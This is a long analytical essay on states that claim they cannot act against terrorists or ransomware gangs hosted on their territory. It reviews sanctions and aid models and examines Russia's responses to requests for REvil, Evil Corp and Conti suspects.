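Bapat and colleagues' main prediction was that states of middling capacity are the most likely to face sanctions. They tested it against the United States' record from 1970 to 2005. Their sample was the 85 countries where terrorists had attacked American interests, excluding NATO allies, other members of the Group of Eight and other major powers. The United States imposed sanctions on these countries 164 times. The study measured capacity by income per head and by two indices of how far a government reaches into its population's economic life.

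The chance of sanctions rose with capacity and then fell, as predicted. The pattern was clear in three of four versions of the analysis. In the fourth, which used the logarithm of income, the estimates for the richest countries were too imprecise to confirm the fall. The number of attacks on American interests in a country made no significant difference to its chance of facing sanctions.

These results show which states the United States punished, but not whether it judged them correctly. Checking that would require an independent list of which states really were sponsors, and no such list exists. Frequent sanctions against middling states are equally consistent with good judgement, bad judgement and guesswork.

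Many of the sanctions may have been unrelated to terrorism. Bapat and colleagues count American sanctions imposed for any purpose, arguing that governments often punish suspected sponsors on other stated grounds. This is plausible for Syria, which the United States sanctioned over drug trafficking in the mid-1990s, though few people considered it important in the drug trade. But in the same analysis, a country that had just turned from democracy to dictatorship had four to five times the odds of facing sanctions, other things being equal, which suggests that a good many of the 164 sanctions were about coups. Bapat and colleagues read the lack of a link between sanctions and the number of attacks as support for their argument that capacity matters more than harm, but one would also expect no link if most of the sanctions had nothing to do with terrorism.

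Between 1945 and 2005, governments threatened states with sanctions for hosting foreign terrorists in only 25 cases and imposed them in 15. Four of the 15 had a good result, and in all four someone had also used or threatened military force.

### Aid that ends when the problem does

Aid to weak host states can also give even an honest one a reason to act slowly against terrorists, because the aid would end once the terrorists were defeated. Economists call this moral hazard. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, modelled it for American military aid and found that host states have little reason to defeat the terrorists completely.

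The second result of his model is that aid can keep terrorists out of power even though they survive, because a host that lives partly on the aid has less reason to make a deal with them. Data on terrorist groups from 1997 to 2006 supported both results. The United States may therefore have gained something from the aid, even though it didn't eliminate the groups.

The incentive to feign inability is strongest where aid closely follows attacks, as American aid did. In *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket*, Boutton describes work with David Carter which found that the frequency and severity of attacks on American interests strongly predicted how much aid a country received. Colombia, Peru and the Philippines fought long insurgencies that drew little American attention until those interests were in danger.

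Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, had a chance to learn that American aid rose and fell with the threat from al-Qaeda. Aid increased after the group bombed the destroyer *USS Cole* in 2000, and the United States cut it in 2005, when the threat seemed to have receded. Al-Qaeda prisoners then got out of Yemeni jails in a series of odd escapes, and Saleh made amnesty deals with some of the group's leaders. Al-Qaeda revived, and in 2009 and 2010 it tried to bomb American airliners. A Yemeni official said afterwards, "In retrospect, the planned attacks were a blessing for us." Boutton regards the escapes and amnesties as partly a way to obtain security aid, which Saleh could use against his enemies at home. The official's remark shows that someone in the government was pleased with the effect, but it doesn't prove that anyone let the prisoners escape, since prisoners also escape when prisons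 are badly run.

Not every recipient behaves like this. Boutton found that security aid was associated with significantly more anti-American terrorism where the recipient had a hostile neighbour or a dictator who ruled through personal patronage, because such governments fear other threats more than terrorists and can spend the money on those. Indonesia, which had neither, accepted American help after the 2002 Bali bombing and almost eliminated the threat that Indonesian terrorists posed to other countries.

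Dimant, Krieger and Meierrieks (2020), in *Paying Them to Hate US*, studied 173 countries from 1968 to 2014 and found that more American military aid made a country more likely to produce anti-American terrorism. They used variation in aid that had little to do with conditions in the recipient country, so the result doesn't simply reflect aid going to dangerous places. However, it doesn't single out moral hazard, because people who hate their government may also come to hate the country that arms it.

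Boutton advises donors to tie aid to the effort a government has made, not to the amount of terrorism it suffers. That would remove the reward for leaving the fight unfinished, but *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist* (Powell 2019) shows that a problem remains even if the donor can observe all of that effort.

In his model, a donor pays a weaker state a sum *x* each year, and the state chooses *e*, the probability of solving the donor's problem that year. Once the problem is gone, the payments stop. The state is also left with a permanent yearly cost *a*, such as a new enemy or a less obedient army. The donor can't bind itself to compensate the state later, and the state, having solved the problem, has lost its means of making the donor pay. Suppose the donor would sooner live with the problem than tackle it directly, and would punish slacking by ending the payments. The greatest effort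 it can get is then:

*e* = β(1 − β)*x* / [*a* + β(1 − β)*x*]

Here β measures patience, meaning how much a payment next year is worth compared with the same payment now. When the yearly payment equals the yearly cost of success, a state with a β of 0.9 will accept at most an 8% chance of solving the problem each year, and the problem lasts twelve years on average. If β is 0.99, the chance is about 1% and the problem lasts a century on average. A patient government gives more weight to the permanent cost, so it does less to solve the problem. Powell's opening example is Pakistan, which feared that the Americans would leave it alone with the enemies it had made on their behalf.

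In this model, the donor knows that the state is making very little effort but keeps paying, because even a small chance of success is worth the money. In such a relationship, "we cannot" may be a polite phrase that both sides use without believing it.

Powell also discusses a model by Padró i Miquel and Yared in which the donor sees only unreliable signs of a state's effort. Even the best workable arrangement in this model includes periods of punishment. To deter slacking, the donor must sometimes carry out its threats after bad luck, which hurts a state that was trying.

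### When the host really does face a bill

A government may sincerely want to stop an activity but be unwilling to pay the full cost alone. Suppose a gang in state H earns 10 million dollars a year from crimes abroad and spends 2 million on its operations. It will stop only if it expects at least 8 million in penalties. If each million in expected penalties costs H half a million in police work, H needs to spend 4 million. But because the victims are foreign, the gang costs H only 1 million a year, in lost reputation. H will therefore do nothing unless outsiders contribute at least 3 million.

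Under the counterfactual definition, H is able but unwilling to stop the gang. Still, its complaint about money is accurate, and a grant would be cheaper for everyone than sanctions. H knows its own costs and outsiders don't, so it has an incentive to say it needs six million even if less would be enough. Some apparent cases of feigned inability are therefore attempts to bargain for more money.

Outside governments have sometimes paid to help a state act. When West Germany negotiated the departure of Soviet troops from East Germany in 1990, it was unclear whether the soldiers would obey an order to go home, where many had nowhere to live. West Germany gave 12 billion marks for housing in the Soviet Union, and the soldiers could exchange their East German savings for western marks.

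Some states have used force when a neighbor could not stop attacks from its territory. In March 1916, President Venustiano Carranza of Mexico was fighting several rebel armies and could not stop Pancho Villa's men from raiding Columbus, New Mexico. American troops crossed into Mexico within days. They left early in 1917, after Carranza's forces had shown they could fight Villa's men near the border.

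### Strong leaders and secret promises

A leader's strength affects how outsiders interpret a failure. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) modelled peace talks that extremists try to wreck. After an attack, the other side can't tell whether the moderate leader was unable to prevent it or chose not to. Kydd and Walter found that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side thinks the moderates are strong. If a leader seems too weak to control the extremists, an attack reveals little about his intentions.

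*The Strategies of Terrorism*, by Kydd and Walter, uses the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as its main example. Israelis often asked whether he was unable or unwilling to stop attacks by the Islamist group Hamas. After he won the Palestinian election of 1996 he looked popular and powerful, so further attacks persuaded many Israelis that he could have cracked down and had chosen not to. The inference was reasonable but could have been wrong, because a leader who wins an election may still not know where a bomb-maker is hiding.

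A leader who intends to do nothing would like foreigners to think he is weak, but they can also hear what he says at home, where he usually wants to seem strong.

Even a promise to act may do little to resolve a dispute. *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (Schultz, 2010) studies agreements about policies that one side can change "unilaterally and covertly", such as support for rebels in a neighbouring country. The victim may reject a deal that is better for both sides than fighting if the other side can break it in secret. Historically, support for rebels was associated with a substantially higher risk of military disputes between the two states, and with deadlier and more frequent ones. Schultz concludes that agreements to stop the support are unlikely to reduce this violence unless the victim also makes concessions or someone monitors the deal.

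Pretending to be unable to act makes it even easier for a state to cheat in secret. If H promises to pursue a gang and then warns its members, the police will raid an empty flat, which could also happen in an honest raid. H can then express regret and ask for better equipment. A useful agreement would therefore let outsiders check particular steps, such as by having a foreign officer present when the police plan the raid.

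### What carries over to cybercrime

Much the same incentive applies to ransomware, because outsiders see the damage but not the relationship between a gang and the officials around it, and sanctions cost the governments that impose them. The inference from strong states also applies, but only to where suspects live, since criminals use rented or hijacked servers in well-policed countries too. An independent gang has good reason not to live where the police are able and willing to arrest it, so if suspects whom foreign investigators have named live openly for years under a capable police force, somebody is probably tolerating them.

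The reassurance about weak states does not carry over to ransomware. In the model of Bapat and colleagues, the government can rule out a weak sponsor only because sponsorship costs *k*, which a weak state cannot recover. Training camps and weapons are expensive, but a ransomware gang needs only a few flats, an internet connection and police who leave it alone. Tolerating the gang costs the state almost nothing and may even bring in bribes. When *k* is smaller than *p*, the limit *k*/*p* falls below 1, the lowest possible capacity, so the government cannot rule out any state for being too weak. H's poverty is still a good reason to doubt that it could arrest a gang, but it is not evidence that H wants to.

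Terrorists in the model also want political change, and those in host states may attack to get their hosts sanctioned. A gang, by contrast, wants money. Sanctions on its home country make its earnings harder to spend and may turn its protectors against it, so it has little reason to frame those protectors.

The model's treatment of trade fits some havens poorly. It assumes that sanctions weaken a sponsored group by the same amount however little trade there is to cut, so a low φ only means that the victims lose less by imposing them. In practice, a country that has already lost most of its trade with the victims has little more to lose from sanctions, so its government could refuse openly with little further harm. If it still says that it cannot act, it may be addressing other audiences, such as neutral countries that would rather not take sides.

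The game also departs from reality by including only sponsors and hosts. It leaves out governments that neither control a gang nor want it to succeed but find it convenient to ignore it, and presidents whose security services take bribes. It also lasts only one round, whereas real governments make repeated requests and can compare the replies.

Other models deal with a different doubt, about who attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), written with cyberwarfare in mind, models a defender who gets an unreliable signal of which of several attackers struck and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. That describes the first days after many digital attacks. The model is less useful once investigators have names and addresses, because the question is then what the host state could have done about the people identified.

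State H may not benefit from the harm its runaway AI system causes. The value *V* could instead be the income from a data centre that H doesn't want to switch off, or the secrecy of whatever else is running there. An offer to replace the income would remove the first motive, and using engineers from a country H trusts might ease the worry about secrecy. The threat of sanctions is less effective than usual because the hospitals need help within hours and sanctions take weeks to agree. The threat can still influence H on the day, but only if H expects the truth to come out afterwards and other governments to act on it.

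## Russia's answers to requests for ransomware suspects

Russia's government says that its constitution forbids it to hand over Russians, that it has no extradition treaty with the United States, that American requests for ransomware suspects never arrived or came without evidence, and that Washington ignored Russia's own requests. The first two are claims that it lacks the legal power to act, and the complaint about evidence is a claim that it doesn't know enough. It has not usually claimed that its police are too weak to catch the gangs. Outsiders can check much of what it does say, which they couldn't do with a simple plea of weakness.

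### The constitution and the missing treaty

Article 61 of the Russian constitution forbids the state to extradite Russian citizens. It makes no exception for serious crimes or for countries that would extradite their own citizens to Russia, and parliament cannot amend its chapter through the ordinary process. Even a president willing to extradite a Russian suspect could not lawfully make an exception.

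Russia isn't unusual in barring the extradition of its own citizens. Germany's constitution, for example, bars the extradition of Germans to any country outside the European Union. So when a state cites such a rule, an outside government learns almost nothing about whether that state is sheltering anyone.

Putin once spoke as if the bar on extradition were negotiable. On 13 June 2021, three days before meeting President Biden in Geneva, he told Russian state television that Russia would "naturally" extradite cybercriminals if the United States did the same, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Biden said he was encouraged, KTVZ's *Putin says Russia prepared to extradite cyber criminals to US* reported, but no agreement followed. The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Exchange Cyber Criminals With U.S., Putin Says* (2021) pointed out that Russia's constitution forbids extraditing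 citizens. An agreement with Washington could not have overridden that ban, which is in Article 61, so the offer could have covered only foreigners living in Russia, unless Putin didn't regard the article as a real obstacle.

The lack of an extradition treaty adds little to the constitutional bar. American law generally requires a treaty for extradition, so Washington is in much the same position. Other countries extradite without one. Japan has no extradition treaty with Germany, but it sent Germany a Russian ransomware suspect in October 2026 (The Insider, *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group*, 2026).

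The United States was prepared to do without extradition. In January 2022, a reporter asked a senior American official what would happen to suspects Russia had just arrested, given that there was no extradition treaty. The official replied that Washington expected Russia to pursue "legal action within its own system", according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022). Article 61 did not prevent that. An honest Russia could be distinguished from one sheltering suspects by whether it tried them at home, answered requests for evidence and stopped ongoing attacks.

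### What Putin counted in Geneva

At his press conference after the summit on 16 June 2021, Putin gave figures that Russian officials have relied on since. According to the Kremlin's English transcript, reposted by ginoworld (2021) in *2021 미러 제네바정상회담 뒤 Putin 단독회견문 News conference following Russia-US talks*, he said Russia had received 10 American inquiries in 2020 and two more in 2021, and had given "exhaustive responses" to all twelve. He also said Russia had sent the United States 45 inquiries in 2020 and 35 in the first half of 2021, and had not received one reply.

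Putin said the American inquiries were about cyberattacks on American facilities. He did not say that any of them asked Russia to arrest or extradite anyone, so the figures cannot show how Russia treats requests for suspects. The figures are also one government's count, and neither side has published the letters. An exhaustive response could be a file of customer records from an internet provider, or a page explaining that the police had found nothing.

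If the count is right, Russia has a fair grievance over the 80 unanswered letters. Mutual legal assistance depends on each side expecting help in return, and officials who get no replies have little reason to hurry their own. But the lack of an American reply about an attack on a Russian hospital does not make it harder for Russia to arrest a man in St Petersburg. It could give Russia an understandable motive for not helping, but that would make Russia unwilling rather than unable.

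Putin also cited unnamed American sources for the claim that most of the world's cyberattacks come from American cyberspace and that Russia isn't among the leading countries. Washington was asking about people, but such a ranking mainly reflects where the attacking machines are.

*Chapter 8. Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, describes cooperation under the 1999 US-Russia treaty on mutual legal assistance as "basically frozen for years" until September 2021, which makes the twelve complete answers harder to accept. Russia could still have given them if the inquiries went by another route, such as the line between the two countries' computer emergency teams, but then the inquiries were probably not requests for evidence that a court could use.

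### The dispute over missing requests

In early July 2021 the REvil gang attacked the American software company Kaseya, disrupting 1,500 businesses, according to the German broadcaster DW. Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July and told reporters afterwards that he expected Russia to act against an operation on its soil, even one the state had not sponsored, if the United States supplied enough information about who was behind it.

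According to the Kremlin's summary of the same call, carried by the Armenian news site 1lurer.am (2021), Putin said that American agencies had sent no inquiries in the past month. When a reporter asked an American official about this that afternoon, the official answered that the United States had "relayed multiple specific requests for action" through official channels (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on President Biden's Call*, 2021).

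Both sides may have been telling the literal truth. The Kremlin was talking about one month and about "agencies", while the American official gave no dates and didn't name the channels. Both statements would be accurate if the FBI had written nothing to its Russian counterpart since the summit, but one of Biden's advisers had given names to one of Putin's in person. How Russia received the names would matter to a Russian prosecutor preparing a trial, but much less to a government deciding whether to start an investigation.

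Russia's complaint about evidence is stronger than its complaint about paperwork. In June 2021 Putin said that his American accusers had never produced any proof, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Artur Lyukmanov, a foreign ministry official, was more constructive in NAMIB's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022). He wanted governments and their competent agencies to investigate incidents directly and put aside "unsubstantiated assessments". This is reasonable as far as it goes, because American investigators often withhold how they traced an attack, and a decent police force needs more than a foreign minister's public accusation to arrest someone.

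But even without a finished case from abroad, a good lead should be enough for Russia to start investigating a suspect who lives there, since his bank records, telephone records and neighbours are there too. The complaint can also be checked. If missing evidence was what held Russia back, arrests should have followed when some evidence arrived in the autumn of 2021.

### REvil, from the talks to the releases

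American and Russian officials began discussing ransomware before Geneva, after an attack in May shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led the Russian team, and Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, led the American team. By September they had revived the 1999 treaty. According to PIR Center, the United States then began sending "missing materials", which let the Russian authorities start moving against several groups, including REvil.

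On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had broken up the ransomware group REvil. Meduza's *Russian FSB busts ransomware group REvil at U.S. request* (2022) lists searches at 25 addresses linked to 14 members, in and around Moscow and St Petersburg and in the Lipetsk region. The FSB seized 426 million roubles (about $5.6 million), $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 luxury cars. It said it had acted on an American request that contained information about the group's leader, and that it had told the Americans the results, according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*.

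The senior official on the White House call credited Biden's diplomacy for the arrests and said that one of the men arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that two others were alleged to be behind the Kaseya attack.

The charges were much less serious than the accusations. The FSB announced only one charge, under part 2 of Article 187 of the criminal code, which covers the illegal circulation of means of payment and carries up to seven years in prison. Extortion by an organised group carries up to fifteen.

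Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The United States withdrew from the working group in March, and by early April Khramov was complaining that the White House had closed the channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*.

The case then took more than two years to reach a verdict. The Record's *REvil members sentencing* reports that judges postponed hearings several times because prosecutors disagreed about the case, and that only eight of the 14 detainees came to trial. The actual drop may have been smaller, because Meduza noted at the time that the FSB had not disclosed how many people it had arrested.

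On 25 October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg convicted Artem Zayets, Alexey Malozemov, Daniil Puzyrevsky and Ruslan Khansvyarov. According to Security Affairs' *REvil ransomware group member sentenced*, the court found all four guilty of the payment offence, and Puzyrevsky and Khansvyarov also guilty of using and distributing malware. Security Affairs reports sentences of four and a half to six years, while The Record reports that the longest was six and a half. In June 2025 a court sentenced the other four defendants to five years for card fraud and released them.

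The releases are mostly explained by time already served. Russian law counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony. The roughly 41 months from January 2022 to June 2025 therefore count as about 62, slightly more than the five years the court imposed. If there was any leniency, it was in the earlier choice of charges. None of the eight convictions was for the attacks on Colonial Pipeline or Kaseya.

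### Cooperation cut short, or a gesture

Russian officials still count the REvil case as a success of US-Russian cooperation, as Khramov did again in December 2025 in TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. On this reading, Russia did what it had always said it would do. It received usable information through a proper channel, made arrests about four months later and kept the men locked up for years, but the Americans ended the cooperation. To prove extortion, a prosecutor needs statements from the victims, and these were foreign companies, most of which were unlikely to help a Russian court during the war. That left only the offences he could prove with what the FSB had seized.

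Sceptics thought the arrests were a gesture. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reports that some cybersecurity observers said the arrests could have happened months earlier and now conveniently drew attention away from the Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border. The White House official said the two matters were unrelated "in our mind" but declined to speak for the Kremlin's motives. The administration was crediting its own diplomacy for the arrests, which gave it some reason to see them as unrelated to Ukraine.

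By January 2022 REvil was also of little value, because a foreign police operation had forced its servers offline the previous October. That made it about the best gang to give up for a government that wanted to please Washington without losing much.

The dates help a little in choosing between these readings. The FSB announced the narrow charge on the day of the raids, when the channel was open and Russia already had American information about the leader's extortion. The American withdrawal two months later cannot have caused that choice. It might still explain why prosecutors never added extortion, since police in many countries hold suspects on whatever charge is easiest to prove and add others later. The case did widen to some extent, as two of the defendants were also convicted of malware offences.

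The sceptics' explanation is slightly more convincing than Russia's. It accounts for the timing, the choice of gang and the opening charge. Russia's explanation accounts well for the missing extortion charges and for the years in jail, which a mere gesture would not have required. Both could well be partly right, if investigators took the case seriously and their superiors let them start it at a convenient time.

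On both readings Russia was able to act, which matters more to an outside government choosing between help and pressure. The FSB said that the American request concerned the gang's leader and that the FSB itself had identified all the gang's members. Either the Americans had supplied more than the FSB admitted, or Russian investigators found most of the gang on their own. If the latter, missing American evidence had not been much of an obstacle to finding people.

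### After the Americans left

Since 2022 Russia has usually answered that Washington ended the cooperation. Oleg Syromolotov, a deputy foreign minister, told TASS that Washington had done so without explanation. According to PIR Center's more candid account, the United States announced after the invasion of Ukraine that there could be no business as usual, and suspended its cooperation with Russia.

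The American withdrawal deprived Russia of information and gave Moscow a better excuse than before, but it did not end the treaty. In Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025), Khramov says cooperation could restart under the 1999 agreement, which he describes as still in effect. American prosecutors could therefore ask Russia for one named suspect's bank records and announce the date of the request. A refusal or a long silence would be much better evidence than another argument over who broke off the talks, and an answer would be even better.

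Russian police could also act on newspaper reports without the working group. Qilin, a gang that rents its ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds, appeared in 2022, the year the channel closed. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that the gang demanded $2.9 billion worldwide over four years and collected more than $140 million. German investigators have identified three of its leading members, who they believe are in Russia. Even if Moscow can truthfully say that Germany never asked for them, it can no longer say that it has not heard of the gang.

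### Arrests on holiday

Foreign police now catch Russian suspects mainly when they travel. Vladimir K., 28, whose full surname has not been given, worked for the Qilin gang mainly as a developer, according to police in North Rhine-Westphalia. Their investigation began with an attack on a local logistics company in September 2024. They got into the gang's network and K.'s computer, and learned that he was planning a trip to Japan. Japanese police detained him in Osaka on 26 May 2026 while he was on holiday. Japan then sent him to Germany, and he arrived in Frankfurt on 2 October.

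The United States has secured the extradition of three Russians accused of cybercrime since June, from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). One of them, Searzhudin Aktulayev, allegedly helped send malicious files to about 80,000 users of a website for freelance workers in 2016 and 2017. Cyprus arrested him in May 2025 and handed him over 15 months later. The three cases involve malware, bank fraud and hacking rather than ransomware in particular.

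Eckel writes in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* that Russian hackers are relatively rarely detained abroad these days, and that Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee arrested in Thailand, appears to have been careless. Suspects can avoid arrest by staying in Russia or choosing their destinations carefully.

Russia has long treated the arrest of its citizens abroad on American charges as a hunt for Russians. In 2013 its foreign ministry advised citizens who feared an American warrant to avoid countries that extradite to the United States, and in 2014 it called the seizure of the hacker Roman Seleznev in the Maldives a kidnapping. Russia has sometimes also requested the suspect's extradition. After Czech police arrested Yevgeniy Nikulin in 2016 for the Americans, who accused him of hacking LinkedIn, Russia requested him over an alleged theft of a few thousand dollars in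 2009. The Czechs sent him to the United States. Russia had not put Nikulin on trial for the theft while he was living in Moscow, which makes its request harder to explain as an honest government's wish to try its own citizen at home.

Other suspects have returned to Russia in prisoner exchanges. In August 2024 the United States released Seleznev, who was serving 27 years, and Vladislav Klyushin, who had made millions by trading on stolen company reports, and Putin met their plane. In February 2025 the United States exchanged Alexander Vinnik, who had run a cryptocurrency exchange used by criminals, for the American teacher Marc Fogel. In January 2026 France exchanged Daniil Kasatkin, a basketball player whom the United States wanted in a ransomware case, for the researcher Laurent Vinatier. Russia clearly wants such people back, but it has bargained just as hard for spies and a convicted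 murderer, so the exchanges don't prove that it gives hackers special protection.

An arrest in 2026 gives some support to Russia's complaint about American evidence. On 28 June Armenia detained a Russian tourist, Aleksandr Yuryevich Ermakov, at the request of the United States, which wanted an Aleksandr Ermakov over REvil's attacks. His lawyers say the man the United States wants is Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov, who is already under sanctions. According to SC Media's *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity* (2026), they complain that the American charges and the Interpol notice left out the patronymic, the middle name taken from a father's name. Three weeks later the tourist was still in custody, and his brother said in РИА Новости's *Россиянину Ермакову могут продлить арест в Армении на 60 дней* (2026) that the arrest might be extended.

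The other Ermakov was at home. Килячкова (2026) reports in *Хакер-тезка задержанного в Армении россиянина уже отбывает наказание в России* that a Russian court convicted him in 2024 and gave him two years' restriction of freedom. This means curfews and travel limits rather than prison, a mild sentence if he did what the Americans allege. Russia has a court file on him and passport records for both men. Its officials could, in an afternoon, send Armenia proof of which Ermakov is which, without extraditing anyone.

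## What Russia's police and security services have shown they can do

In 2016 the FSB, the Interior Ministry and the National Guard arrested fifty people across 15 Russian regions on suspicion of stealing 1.7 billion roubles ($25.5 million) from the country's banks, according to The Moscow Times' *Fifty Russian Hackers Arrested for Stealing $25.5M*. Russia could therefore identify, find and raid the members of a scattered gang of hackers.

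An old case is weak evidence about today's police, but recent arrests also suggest that they can catch cybercriminals. In October 2025, police in and around Moscow detained three suspected developers of Meduza Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency (unrelated to the news site Meduza). The Record's *Three suspected developers of Meduza Stealer malware arrested in Russia* calls this a rare crackdown on domestic cybercrime. The arrests followed the hack of a government body, according to Hackread's *Russia Arrests Meduza Stealer Developers After Government Hack*.

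In both cases the hackers had harmed Russian institutions. It is harder to establish what the same agencies do about hackers who harm only foreigners, and much of the published evidence comes from one company.

### A security firm's theory of managed crime

Recorded Future, a private firm that sells intelligence about digital threats, has published three reports on what it calls a "dark covenant" between the Russian state and cybercriminals. The first, in 2021, sorted their ties into direct links, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement. The second, in 2023, described how the invasion of Ukraine led some gangs to pledge allegiance to the Kremlin and others to split. The third, *Dark Covenant 3.0* (October 2025), claims that since 2023 Russia has moved from passive tolerance to "active management", in which the authorities choose whom to arrest and whom to leave alone.

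The firm drew on Russian court and media reports, criminals' posts on forums and Telegram, leaked private chats, and announcements from Operation Endgame, a series of multinational raids that began in May 2024. It found that Russia tended to arrest people who moved money or rented out servers, but spare the leaders of ransomware gangs who might be useful to its intelligence services.

The best example of arrests is the case of Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized infrastructure and funds from Cryptex and two other money-laundering services run by Sergei Ivanov. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, announced that it had detained nearly 100 people and seized $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future reasons that nobody could prepare so many arrests in several regions in a week, so Russian authorities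 must already have been watching Ivanov's business. This is convincing evidence that Russia could act, but less convincing evidence that it had been protecting him, because police who were still building a case would also have had to move fast once the foreign seizures alerted their suspects.

Another of the firm's examples fits the theory less well. In April 2025 police arrested two heads of Aeza, a hosting company that ransomware groups used. But the case concerned BlackSprut, an online drug market that Aeza had allegedly hosted, and the United States did not sanction Aeza until July. This looks like a drugs case against people whose customers also included hackers.

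Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four Russians whom German police placed on Europe's most-wanted list in 2025 as members of the Trickbot gang, from which the Conti ransomware group grew. One of them is Vitaly Kovalev, known online as "Stern", whom the Germans identify as Conti's leader. Recorded Future did find signs of quieter police work. Russian media reported the arrest of a fifth man, Fyodor Andreev, two months after the Germans named him, and in September 2024 another Conti member told an associate that he had been released from custody.

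Readers have good reasons to be careful with these reports. Recorded Future sells the kind of intelligence it presents, and outsiders can't check its private collections. It wrongly dates the REvil arrests of January 2022 to 2023 and wrongly describes the prison terms as suspended sentences. It calls the change since 2023 "measurable" but supports this with a series of cases, not a count of how many known suspects the police pursued before and after that year. It also treats both arrests and releases as theatre and the absence of arrests as protection, so it is hard to think of anything the Russian police could do, short of convicting Kovalev, that would count against the theory. The firm concedes that the events it cites are "indicators, not dispositive proof".

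News stories in The Record aren't independent confirmation of Recorded Future's claims, because Recorded Future publishes The Record. Independent support has to come from foreign governments, academics and the criminals themselves.

### Two sellers of the same kind of program

Enforcement is selective when a state applies a law to some offenders and not to others who commit the same offence. Comparing Cryptex with Conti doesn't quite establish selective enforcement, because a money launderer and a ransomware developer commit different offences.

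A better comparison is between Meduza Stealer and Lumma, a competing program that also steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Operation Endgame took down Lumma's infrastructure in 2025, but by the end of August its sellers were advertising updates on a Russian-language forum. In July 2026 the European Union sanctioned two men, Maksim Voronin and Maksim Gordienko, for developing and distributing Lumma. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) mentions no Russian case against either. Lumma's developers, whose victims included European companies and public services, were therefore apparently still free, while Meduza's were in custody after the hack of a government body. The EU's uncertainty about who the two men were weakens the comparison. It calls them only "allegedly" Russian and gives no address for either, so Russian police may have had less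 information to work with.

In March 2026, police in the southern Russian city of Taganrog detained a man suspected of running LeakBase, a market for stolen data with more than 147,000 registered users. The forum's rules barred the sale of data about Russia, according to The Record's *Russia detains alleged admin of LeakBase cybercrime forum weeks after global crackdown*, so the arrest doesn't fit a simple rule that only Russian victims matter. The FBI and its partners had seized the site's domains earlier that month. Russia was not among the 13 countries whose authorities the US Department of Justice (2026) listed as having assisted. Europol, the EU's police agency, denied any part in the Russian arrest, according to Knobloch's *LeakBase*. Russia found and detained a suspect four years after its cyber talks with Washington ended, which weakens the excuse that it can't act without them.

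### Evil Corp's family connections

Evil Corp, a Moscow gang led by Maksim Yakubets, stole more than $100 million from companies in dozens of countries, according to a 2019 American indictment described by The Moscow Times (2024). The fullest official account is *Evil Corp* (2024), by Britain's National Crime Agency. According to the agency, Yakubets brought in his father, brother and cousins, the gang worked from premises in Moscow that included two cafés, and before 2019 Russian intelligence services gave it tasks that included attacks on NATO allies.

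Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, is a former senior officer of Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. According to the British agency, after the United States indicted and sanctioned gang members in December 2019, Benderskiy used his influence to make sure that the Russian authorities did not pursue them. If so, the gang members were protected, not just tolerated. The agency doesn't publish the intelligence behind the claim, and its government is hostile to Russia's. But reporters had found the family tie before British and American officials confirmed it in 2024. According to RFE/RL's *U.S., British Authorities Publicly Link Ex-FSB Officer To Notorious Russian Ransomware Group*, the outlet discovered evidence that the father-in-law had served in an elite FSB unit, and the link was public by 2019.

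Public evidence shows that the suspects lived openly. Videos show Yakubets spinning his Lamborghini in circles in public, according to The Record. The United States had offered a reward for Igor Turashev's arrest since 2019, yet in December 2022 he came third in a programming contest held by the Wagner mercenary group. Russian police wouldn't have needed advanced computer skills to find either man.

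A more blatant case appears in the American charges over the 2014 hacking of Yahoo, which Nershi and Grossman (2022) recount in *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*. The hacker Alexsey Belan fled to Russia after his arrest in a European country, and the United States and Interpol asked Russia to arrest him. According to the charges, two FSB officers instead recruited him for a break-in that exposed 500 million Yahoo accounts. They also allegedly told him about the American case against him and let him enrich himself on the side. No Russian court has examined these accusations. If they are true, Russia could have arrested Belan, because FSB officers were working with him.

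### What Conti's members told one another

In February 2022 the Conti gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In response, a Ukrainian member gave the gang's internal files to a researcher, who published them. The files included more than 60,000 chat messages from the previous thirteen months, most of them about salaries, holidays and the difficulty of reaching colleagues.

Stern heard from a government insider that Russian police had reopened a case against the gang at the request of the United States. The insider assured him that there would be no serious investigation but advised him to "lay low" for at least ten days. Stern and a manager called Mango also discussed an FSB request to hack Bellingcat, a group of journalists that had investigated the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They agreed because they were "patriots", and later handed over stolen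 documents.

The tip-off is directly relevant to feigned inability because Washington could have mistaken the dropped case for an honest failure. The messages are more credible than a public boast because the members were writing to one another. But Stern was repeating what his source had told him, and the source may have exaggerated his influence to earn a fee.

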